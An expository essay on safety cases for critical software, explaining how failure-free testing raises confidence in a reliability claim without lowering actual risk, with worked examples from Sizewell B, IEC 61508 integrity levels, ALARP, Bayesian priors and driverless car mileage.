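# Why testing raises confidence in a safety claim without directly reducing risk

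## What a safety case claims, and how risk differs from confidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run nuclear reactors, railways or offshore platforms write safety cases, and regulators examine them before deciding whether the equipment may operate. Much of the evidence comes from testing, but a test that finds no fault leaves the equipment unchanged, so it is not obvious how such a test improves safety.

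The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, is a computer that has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. The station's safety case required it to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when a shutdown was needed. Engineers can test it with simulated emergencies, which take about five minutes each. Suppose it has already passed 3,600 of these tests and passes another thousand over the next three and a half days.

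The machine still runs the same 100,000 lines of code. If a programmer left a mistake in them, it is still there, and the same combination of sensor readings will still trigger it. People who live near the station are in as much danger as they were at the start of the week, but the engineers can now be more confident in the system. According to the UK Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), some 4,600 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence that a system meets a 1-in-1,000 target. The same formula gives about 97% for 3,600 tests, so the extra thousand tests raised confidence by a little under two percentage points.

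### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, into three parts: claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, including test results, records of how the programmers worked, and mathematical analysis of the code. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

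The reasoning in a safety case usually goes in stages. For a shutdown system, the main claim might rest on the record of 4,600 passed tests and on a smaller claim that the simulated emergencies occur in the same proportions as real ones would. The smaller claim needs its own evidence, perhaps a study of how faults arise in reactors of that type. If the smaller claim is false, even a long test record is much weaker evidence than it seems.

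In an aviation example from Rushby, an engineer argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation, and somebody has to establish that too. Nobody can think of every circumstance a system will meet or everything that could go wrong with it, so Rushby concludes that no such argument is an absolute guarantee.

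Testing every case would take too long. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations considered a hypothetical system that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 100⁵⁰ possible inputs, though not all are feasible, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10⁹² years. The committee regarded this system as modest compared with some real ones.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is revising the principles that its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) states that producing a safety case does not by itself ensure safety, because the operator must also put into practice what the case requires. For example, if a case relies on scheduled maintenance, the operator has to carry out that maintenance.

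### The failure rate, and how sure anyone is of it

The 1-in-1,000 figure for Sizewell B is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails when it is needed. This measure suits equipment that sits idle most of the time. For equipment that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, engineers use a rate of failure per hour instead.

Software can have a probability of failure even though a program that fails on a certain input will fail every time it meets that input in the same circumstances. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recall that some software experts once rejected the idea of software reliability because such failures aren't random. They reply that nobody knows beforehand which inputs will cause a failure, or when those inputs will occur in service. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) measures this uncertainty.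 If the inputs that cause failure account for 1 in 2,000 of the emergencies that arise in practice, the program's pfd is 1 in 2,000, whether or not anyone ever finds that out.

Usually nobody knows the exact probability of failure on demand (pfd), and this brings in a second probability. Bloomfield and colleagues separate uncertainty about how the system will behave from uncertainty in the assessment of the system. Confidence belongs to the assessment and is the justified degree of belief that a claim is true. "The pfd is below 1 in 1,000" is a claim about the system, while "We are 99% sure that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000" is about how strongly the assessors have good reason to believe that claim. The two are easy to confuse because both contain a probability, but either probability can change without the other changing.

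The extra thousand tests changed the confidence but not the pfd. The pfd can also fall without justifying more confidence. An engineer who rewrites part of a program for an unrelated reason may remove a fault that nobody had noticed, which lowers the pfd. Confidence should not rise, and should probably drop, because the earlier tests were run on the old version of the program.

The first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows that a pfd can rise while confidence stays high. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and it failed when Ariane 5 subjected the guidance unit to higher accelerations than it had met before. The code may have been correct for the old rocket, but it was wrong for the new one, so its chance of failure jumped without any edit. People still trusted it because of its record on the old rocket, and somebody reportedly vetoed tests under Ariane 5 conditions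 because of their cost. The definition of a safety case includes a stated use and environment because a system's pfd depends on its setting, and evidence from one setting may justify little confidence in another.

The same evidence can also support different claims at different levels of confidence. For example, 4,600 tests without a failure justify 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 1,000, but only about 37% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000. Reaching 99% confidence in the stricter claim takes about 46,000 such tests, or about 160 days of continuous running at five minutes a test. An assessor without that much time can keep confidence high by weakening the claim. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, something like this happened at Sizewell B, where doubts about how the supplier had developed the software led assessors to credit the system with ten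 times less reliability than they otherwise would have.

The assessors and the regulator agreed that the evidence about the development process, the analysis of the finished software and the results of some testing were together enough to support a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Other people still wanted a further programme of tests that would reproduce the emergencies a real reactor would face, in realistic proportions, so that the results would give a direct estimate of the pfd. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations pointed out that these critics wanted greater confidence in the same reliability claim, not a claim of higher reliability. The committee could find no objective basis for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

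The lack of a rule for this is surprising, because British safety law has one for deciding how much safety is enough.

### ALARP and its three bands

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually describe this as a duty to reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already applied the test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), where it had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court weighed the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, in the passage that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes as the key authority.

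Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, inspectors compare the risk that a further measure would remove with the sacrifice it would require in money, time or trouble. The comparison is deliberately weighted towards safety, so an operator may refuse the measure only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. If the sacrifice is only somewhat greater than the gain, the measure is still compulsory. Inspectors disregard what a particular operator can afford. The guide summarises the test in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? Operators answer mainly with reasoned argument, often supported by a cost-benefit analysis that puts a money value on the harm avoided.

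Regulators press these questions harder when the risk is larger to begin with. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands. HSE calls the top band "unacceptable", though many engineers call it "intolerable".

| Band | Risk of death to an individual, per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to carry on |
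| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

Arguments are mostly about risks in the middle band. Near the top of the band, an operator may leave a risk alone only if reducing it is impracticable or grossly expensive for the improvement it brings. Near the bottom, the operator may leave it alone if the cost would simply exceed the improvement. The upper limit seldom decides whether a risk is acceptable, because most industries are well below it. Even in construction, one of the dangerous trades, about 1 in 21,000 British workers died at work in 1999/2000.

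HSE describes the figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and they cover only risks of death. In 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles. ONR bases its 2026 draft on the same figures.

### Why evidence does not fit the test

An ALARP argument has to include the amount of risk that a measure would remove. For a piece of equipment, this amount can be hard to estimate, but its meaning is clear.

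Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a failure to shut down would cause £1 billion of harm, and the protection system has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is £1 million a year. A device that halves the pfd reduces the expected harm by £500,000 a year, or £20 million over a forty-year life before discounting. The operator must install the device unless it costs grossly more than £20 million.

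If the system passes a thousand more tests, its pfd is still 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, the tests avoid no harm, so any cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Applied strictly, the gross disproportion test would let an operator refuse every request for evidence on the ground that evidence does not make the plant any safer. No regulator could accept that, because a nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case, which must support its claims with evidence.

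Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, met this problem when they tried to work out how much evidence is enough for software. *Software Safety Assurance – What Is Sufficient?* (2009) observes that generating more evidence can "only increase confidence in a safety claim", so the cost-benefit test cannot count its benefit as a reduction in risk. This is true of the evidence itself, but a failed test may lead an engineer to repair a fault, which does reduce risk.

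The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations had made nearly the same point twelve years earlier, when it distinguished the work needed to achieve a given reliability from the work needed to demonstrate it. ALARP covers the work of achieving reliability but, as the committee understood the law, not the work of demonstrating it. How much demonstration to require is a judgement for the assessors, which the operator and regulator can negotiate. That describes what happened at Sizewell B fairly well, but it gives neither side a reason to stop at one amount of testing rather than another. Members of the committee's study group wanted a companion principle, that people should be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP). Hawkins and Kelly proposed weighing each gap in the evidence, which they called an assurance deficit, against the cost of closing it.

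Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues later built the distinction into the structure of the safety case. They proposed separating it into a safety argument, which contains the direct claims about the system, and a linked confidence argument, which contains the reasons to believe the safety argument. A reader can then see whether a given test report is meant to show that the engineers dealt with a hazard or that somebody checked.

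The zero in the sum above depends on what "risk" means. Actual risk is the expected harm given the system's true failure rate and how it is used, regardless of what anyone believes. Estimated risk is the harm an assessor expects after averaging over the possible failure rates, weighted by how probable the assessor thinks each one is.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 in 2,000, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 1 in 700, although the true pfd is one figure or the other. If the system then passes a thousand tests, the assessor can almost rule out 1 in 100, and the average drops to about 1 in 2,000. The tests have reduced the estimated risk by nearly two-thirds without changing the actual risk. Safety engineers disagree about whether an operator may count that as a reduction in risk.

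## How failure-free testing raises confidence in an unchanged system

The figure of 4,600 tests comes from a calculation. A system whose probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p passes any one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 has a 99% chance of passing ten tests without a failure, so ten passes are almost no evidence that a system's pfd is lower than that. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests is about 37%, and its chance of passing 4,603 is slightly less than 1%. A system with a higher pfd has an even smaller chance. After 4,603 passes, an engineer can therefore conclude that either the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 or the system passed by luck, which had a chance of less than 1%. In classical statistics this counts as 99% confidence.

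To claim with confidence C that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below p, a system must pass at least ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) tests without a failure. For small p, this is about 3/p tests at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%, so a claim ten times stricter needs about ten times as many tests. The formula assumes that the pfd stays the same throughout testing.

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) worked out the numbers for IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. The last column of the table assumes five minutes a test, as at Sizewell B.

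| Level | Claim about the pfd | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence | Testing time for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 4 hours |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1.6 days |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |

### What the 99% means

The chance that a claim is true can be much lower than the classical confidence in it. Suppose 99 out of every 100 systems from a supplier have a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000, and the other one has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. A buyer picks a system at random and it passes 4,603 tests. The buyer now has 99% confidence, in the classical sense, that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. But the chance that this is the better system is only about 39%, because the worse systems are so much more common and any of them could have passed by luck.

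The classical 99% describes the method. If the pfd were 1 in 1,000 or higher, fewer than 1 in 100 such test programmes would end without a failure. To get the probability that a claim about this particular system is true, an assessor needs Bayes' theorem and a prior, which is the assessor's starting belief about how likely each possible pfd is. After n passes, the assessor multiplies the belief in each pfd by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that pfd would have passed them all, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This removes nearly all the belief in high pfds but little of the belief in low ones.

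The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The area under (1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1), and the part of it below some limit y is [1 − (1 − y)ⁿ⁺¹]/(n + 1). Dividing the part by the whole gives the confidence that the pfd is below y:

confidence after n passes = 1 − (1 − y)ⁿ⁺¹

With this prior, 4,602 passes justify 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000, one fewer than in the classical calculation. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 99% confidence as a chance of more than 99 in 100 that the claim is true. That is the Bayesian meaning, and their figures fit it if the prior is uniform.

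A uniform prior is a strange starting belief about a reactor's protection system, though. It implies a 50% chance that the system would fail in more than half of all emergencies, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it meets the target. Most assessors who have seen how the engineers designed the system and checked the code would start with a better opinion of it, but few could justify a complete prior distribution.

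*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses a method that requires less from the assessor, who states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the pfd is no higher than 1 in 10,000". The method then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief. For a target of 1 in 1,000, it puts the 90% at 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where passed tests reduce it most slowly. Even with this prior, about 2,700 passes are enough for 99% confidence. The saving of 1,900 tests comes entirely from the 90% belief, so it is justified only if the design evidence supports that figure.

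### Conditions the tests have to meet

The formula is valid only if each kind of input appears in testing as often as it does in real use. Testing that meets this condition is called operational testing. Suppose 1 emergency in 100 is a burst pipe, and a protection system mishandles 1 burst pipe in 20 but nothing else. Its pfd is 1 in 2,000. If the simulator produces burst pipes ten times too rarely, the pfd will appear to be 1 in 20,000, and running more tests on the same simulator will not correct the error.

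Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the tests must be identical to the mix in service, not just similar. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Operating records usually leave this mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail, even though the old and new inputs differ only in that combination.

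Conditions that nobody thought of as inputs can matter too. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The checker also has to recognise every failure. If the checker misses half of them at random, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p/2)ⁿ, so 4,600 apparent passes support a pfd below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the checker can never detect a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will provide evidence about it. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations wanted every result judged absolutely correctly and every class of emergency simulated at its true frequency, and warned that neither is easy.

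The tests must also be independent, or multiplying their probabilities together would not be justified. If an engineer runs one simulated emergency 4,600 times on a program that always responds in the same way, the runs provide no more evidence than a single test. Independence also fails when a program carries state over from one test to the next. Many reactor protection systems avoid this by returning to the same starting state after each demand, which makes them unusually well suited to this kind of testing.

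An operating system is much less suitable. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use one in a SIL 3 application and has logged about 100 million hours without a failure. The client cannot simply put those hours into the formula, even though 46 million would seem to be enough for SIL 3, which requires fewer than one failure per 10 million hours for equipment that works continuously. An operating system retains information about what has happened since it started up, so only a complete run from start-up to shutdown can count as one trial. The exact sequence of inputs in any run will probably never occur again, and Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how the client could show that future use will match the record.

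### Carrying a record over to a new version

The software version also has to stay the same. In many physical structures, a small change has a small effect, so a slightly thinner beam is usually slightly weaker. Software is less predictable, because changing one character can affect a single rare case or stop the whole program. A cautious tester therefore restarts the failure-free count from zero after every change, including a repair.

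Companies often have a long record with an older version of a system, or with the same version in another setting, and want to use it as evidence. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508 allows it only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Salako and colleagues consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to decide how much less weight it should get.

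They ask how confident the assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. The grounds for this confidence vary. The new version may be the old one with a known fault repaired, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Or it may have an extra monitor that can also trigger a shutdown, so it should fail only on emergencies that the old version would also have mishandled. Sometimes the old record comes from tests that engineers deliberately made harder than real service.

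Suppose a company runs driverless cars in one city and plans to start in a second. It wants to be 95% confident that a fatal event will happen there less than once per 100 million miles, and it is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than that in each city. If it had no other record, it would need 75.5 million miles without a death in the second city under the conservative method. But if it has driven 460 million miles without a death in the first city and is 95% sure that the second is no more dangerous, it needs only about 17 million miles without a death in the second, according to the formula of Salako and colleagues.

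If the company is only 80% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, the record from the first does not reduce the requirement. All of the company's 10% doubt about the second city could then come from the possibility that the cars are excellent in the first city and poor in the second, and no amount of driving in the first city counts against that possibility.

Even at 95%, the same possibility means that beyond about 460 million miles, each further safe mile in the first city increases the number of safe miles needed in the second. The longer record makes it more likely that the cars are nearly perfect in the first city, and nothing the company has said rules out that they are poor in the second. Few engineers would believe that a better record in one city is evidence of worse performance in another. When a calculation gives a result like this, the assessor should check whether the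 stated beliefs omit something.

The reduction from 75.5 million miles to 17 million depends on the 95% figure, which cannot be derived from the driving record. The paper suggests estimating it from how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. A company that has not kept records of this has little to base the estimate on.

### Rates too low to test

Testing a protection system to SIL 4 is expensive but possible. Engineers have often set a much stricter target for critical aircraft controls, around one failure per billion hours. Reaching 99% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 525,000 years for one copy of the system.

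In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait was more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Few projects could afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

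Another idea is to extrapolate from the repairs made during development. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input for one program fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But faults become harder to find as they become rarer, and the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of the 23. They would also have to trust that a trend seen over six repairs still holds at failure rates billions of times lower than any they had measured.

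Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing are enough even for the aircraft target. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing saves little time. Systems that receive inputs less often also tend to do more work on each one, and someone still has to check every answer.

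A designer might instead combine two programs, each with a pfd of 1 in 10,000, so that the plant is in danger only if both fail. If they fail independently, both will fail on 1 demand in 100 million. But two teams working on the same problem may find the same parts difficult and make mistakes in the same places. To confirm by testing that the programs fail together so rarely, engineers would need about as many tests as for a single program with the same target. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations said it did not believe claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between programs.

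Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the required levels of dependability were often at or beyond the limit of what engineers could achieve, and that developers of the most critical software usually did not rigorously demonstrate that they had met them.

Such reliability may still be achievable. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations pointed out that some aircraft software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But that record did not exist when somebody had to decide whether the first of those aircraft could carry passengers. It is also fairly weak evidence about the next aircraft's software, which will have new features and probably a different development process.

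Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how long a failure-free record is likely to continue. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior on the probability of failure, a system that has passed n tests in a row has about an even chance of passing the next n. The same holds for hours of operation, so ten million hours without a failure are good evidence about the next hundred thousand hours but little evidence about the next billion.

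### Driverless cars

Fatal car crashes are also rare for the distance driven, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe, which is the distance the 3/p rule gives. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than twelve years to drive that far. For a long time, people cited the figure as a reason why test driving could never show whether driverless cars were that safe.

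Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives a total of just over 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the company would have passed 275 million in July.

RAND's calculation assumes that nobody has died, so the mileage alone does not establish its claim. With one death in the record, the same claim requires about 435 million miles. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the evidence for this broader category is much stronger. Human drivers covering the same distance on similar streets would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or worse, and Waymo's cars had about 3, whoever was at fault. Allowing for chance, the data support 95% confidence in a rate below 0.03 such crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, about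 seven times that limit.

It takes fewer miles to measure how often more common events happen. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (July 2026) reported on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Results like these make it likely that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but that conclusion requires an argument that whatever prevents minor crashes also prevents fatal ones.

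The record also comes from a particular mix of roads and cars. The human benchmark leaves out freeways. Waymo has opened its service in other cities, and in July 2026 it was testing its newest driving system in a different model of car. The 271 million miles therefore cover several settings and versions. How much they count towards the next setting or version depends on the kind of "no worse than before" argument that a proven-in-use claim requires.

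Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. By Waymo's account, the corrected software had reached every car by 17 November. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, and most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the earlier failures do not appear in the crash statistics. Finding out whether the new software stops for school buses requires counting how often it has met one since the repair and how often it stopped.

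## Whether uncertainty about the failure rate is itself part of the risk

Suppose a protection system is either good or bad. If it is good, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If it is bad, its pfd is 0.01, or 1 in 100. From what the assessor knows about the supplier, there is a 90% chance that the system is good. The assessor's average pfd is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

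More than nine-tenths of this figure comes from the 10% chance that the system is bad.

The system then handles 500 simulated emergencies without a failure. A good system would do this with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95.1%, and a bad one with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the system is bad drops from 10% to 0.08%, and the average pfd drops to about 0.000108. With one emergency a year and £1 billion of harm per failure, as in the earlier reactor example, the expected harm drops from £1.09 million a year to about £108,000, although the system itself has not changed.

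On one view, the tests did not reduce the risk, because risk is a property of the system. The plant's expected harm was either £100,000 or £10 million a year all along, and the tests only helped the assessor find out which. Menon, Bloomfield and Clement write in *Interpreting ALARP* (2013) that extra confidence in an estimate clearly "does not change the risk itself", though it can change how people perceive the risk.

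On the other view, nobody knows the true pfd, so the only risk anyone can reason about is the average over its possible values. Tests that rule out high values lower that average. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that, for the kinds of belief engineers usually hold, more confidence means a lower average failure rate, so work done purely to build confidence can count towards the legal duty to reduce risk. Robin Bloomfield is an author of both papers, so the two views are not held by separate groups of researchers.

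### The snake in the mailbox

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) makes the classic case that risk depends on knowledge. It discusses a case in Los Angeles where somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into it carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer. They dislike the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests an absolute risk behind the perception, and they think any supposed absolute risk turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

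The example can support the opposite conclusion equally well. The man's ignorance did not protect him, and the people who knew about the snake were right about the mailbox while he was wrong. Kaplan and Garrick also write that awareness reduces risk, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. But knowing about the hole makes the driver safer only if it leads them to slow down or steer around it.

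A better argument for counting uncertainty about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as part of the risk is that the pfd itself reflects ignorance. Someone who understood the code perfectly and knew which emergency was coming could replace it with 0 or 1. If ignorance about the next emergency can be part of the risk, it is not obvious why ignorance about the pfd can't be.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, about which emergency will come next, from epistemic uncertainty, about the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). Unlimited realistic tests with a perfect checker would remove the epistemic uncertainty, but engineers still would not know which emergency was coming next.

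Kaplan and Garrick make nearly the same distinction. They use "frequency" for what a long series of repetitions would show, which they regard as a hard, measurable number, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. Their full definition of risk is a family of curves that shows how confident the analyst is about each possible frequency of harm. They add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves. Their definition therefore includes the quantity that the other side calls "the risk", but calls it frequency. Much of the dispute is about which quantity should be called "risk", but that still matters to an operator who has a legal duty to reduce it.

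### When the average is the right number, and when it is too little

Anyone who needs a single probability that the system will fail on its next demand should use the mean of the uncertain pfd. Howard (1988) showed in *Uncertainty about Probability* that consistency requires the mean, not the median as people sometimes suggest. For the untested system above, the median and the most likely value are both 0.0001, and using that figure would understate the chance of a failure on the next demand by a factor of eleven.

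The average pfd is not enough to determine the risk over more than one demand. Compare the untested system with another whose pfd is known to be exactly 0.00109. On a single demand, they are equally likely to fail. Suppose two reactors each have a copy of the same system, and each has one emergency. The chance that both copies fail is about 1 in 840,000 for the system with the known pfd and about 1 in 100,000 for the untested system. The chance is higher for the untested system because if one copy is bad, the other is bad too.

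Howard pointed out that when one nuclear plant in a group fails, the probability that a second will fail can rise a great deal. In the example, a failure on the first demand would raise the uncertain system's average pfd from 0.00109 to about 0.0092, while the well-understood system's pfd would stay at 0.00109 after the same failure. Uncertainty about the pfd makes failures cluster, and a regulator who looks only at the average will miss this. Kaplan and Garrick insisted, for a similar reason, that no single number could express a risk.

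### What an assessor can expect from testing

Before the 500 tests started, the chance that all of them would pass was 0.9 × 95.1% + 0.1 × 0.66%, or 85.7%, which left a 14.3% chance of at least one failure.

| Result of 500 tests | Chance beforehand | Chance afterwards that the system is bad | Average pfd afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 85.7% | 0.08% | 0.000108 |
| At least one failure | 14.3% | 69% | 0.0070 |

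Weighting the two averages by their chances gives exactly 0.00109, the figure from before the tests. The weighted average would equal the pre-test figure for any starting beliefs and any number of tests, as long as the assessor forecasts the test results from the same beliefs that produced the pre-test figure. An assessor who expected the tests to lower the average would have a reason to lower it now.

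Experience can easily give the opposite impression, because the estimate falls to a tenth of its old value six times out of seven and rises more than sixfold only one time in seven. An engineer who has seen a few test programmes has probably seen mostly clean ones.

The 0.0070 is an average over runs with different numbers of failures. A bad system should fail about five times in 500 tests and a good one hardly ever, so exactly one failure would be unlikely for either. That result would leave the average failure rate at about 0.0008, slightly lower than before the tests. Two or more failures would mean the system was almost certainly bad.

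An operator has to decide whether to pay for the tests before seeing the results. At that point, the expected reduction in estimated risk is zero, and so is the reduction in actual risk. This weakens the case for counting tests as risk reduction. If the operator may claim a saving of £982,000 a year after a clean run, it should also have to report an increase of nearly £5.9 million a year after a run with failures. Any value the tests have in advance must come from what somebody would do differently after seeing the results.

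The expected change in the estimated failure rate after testing is zero only for the person who holds that estimate. A supplier who is certain that the system is good will expect the assessor's estimate to fall by more than half. The supplier can therefore sincerely believe that testing will reduce the estimated risk, while the assessor, who is less sure of the system, has no reason to expect that.

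### Why doubt pushes the average up

Few real assessors think that only two pfds are possible. To represent beliefs spread over a continuous range, Bloomfield and colleagues used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve. Reactor safety studies often use this distribution too. It has a peak at the most likely pfd and a long tail of higher ones. With parameters μ and σ, the peak is at exp(μ − σ²) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), so

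mean ÷ most likely value = exp(1.5σ²)

The mean depends heavily on σ, which measures how spread out the belief is. The mean is about nine times the most likely value at σ = 1.2 and about 76 times at σ = 1.7.

One analysis kept the most likely probability of failure on demand (pfd) at 0.003, which is inside the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, and varied the spread of the distribution. A narrow curve with a mean of 0.004 corresponds to about 99% confidence that the system is in SIL 2 or better. When that confidence falls to about 67%, the mean reaches 0.01, the boundary with SIL 1. Below 67%, the mean is in SIL 1 even though the most likely pfd is still 0.003.

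Safety assessors often credit a system with one level less than the evidence seems to indicate, and this model supports that practice. It also makes some requirements in IEC 61508 look lax. The standard requires 70% confidence in data on hardware failures, which in this example would put the mean only just inside SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that when a case relies on the quality of the development process and on expert judgement, the claim should perhaps drop by two levels.

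The effect depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose an assessor's beliefs are symmetric around 0.003, so that a pfd of 0.005 is as likely as a pfd of 0.001. If the curve narrows symmetrically around the same centre, the assessor becomes more confident but the mean stays at 0.003. But no pfd can be below zero, so a symmetric curve centred on 0.003 can't go above 0.006. An assessor who thinks the pfd might be 0.05 must therefore have a lopsided curve, which extends much further above 0.003 than below it. The exact formula for the curve matters less, and Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the calculations with a gamma distribution.

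Their comparison keeps the most likely value at 0.003 while confidence rises. This compares two assessors, one sure and one unsure, and does not quite describe how evidence changes one person's beliefs. The unsure assessor has 67% confidence and a mean of 0.01. On that assessor's own beliefs, there is about an 81% chance that the true pfd is worse than 0.003, because the peak of the curve is near its lower end. Learning the exact pfd would make the assessor completely confident, but the expected answer would be 0.01, not 0.003.

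A clean test run lowers the average pfd because it is evidence against high failure rates, and it would do so even if the distribution were symmetric. If an assessor thinks that every pfd between 0 and 0.006 is equally likely, 500 passes reduce the mean from 0.003 to about 0.0017. Bloomfield and colleagues describe operating experience and statistical testing as a way to "cut off" the tail of high failure rates. In a lopsided distribution, that tail contributes a large part of the mean, so a clean run can reduce the mean a lot.

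### Twelve experts and one safety function

To see whether real experts hold lopsided beliefs, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 of them from several European countries to judge a safety function. All were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had many years' experience developing or assessing them. They gave their judgements after a twenty-minute presentation and again after each of three further steps. First they could individually ask for more information, then they saw what the others had been told, and finally they discussed their decisions.

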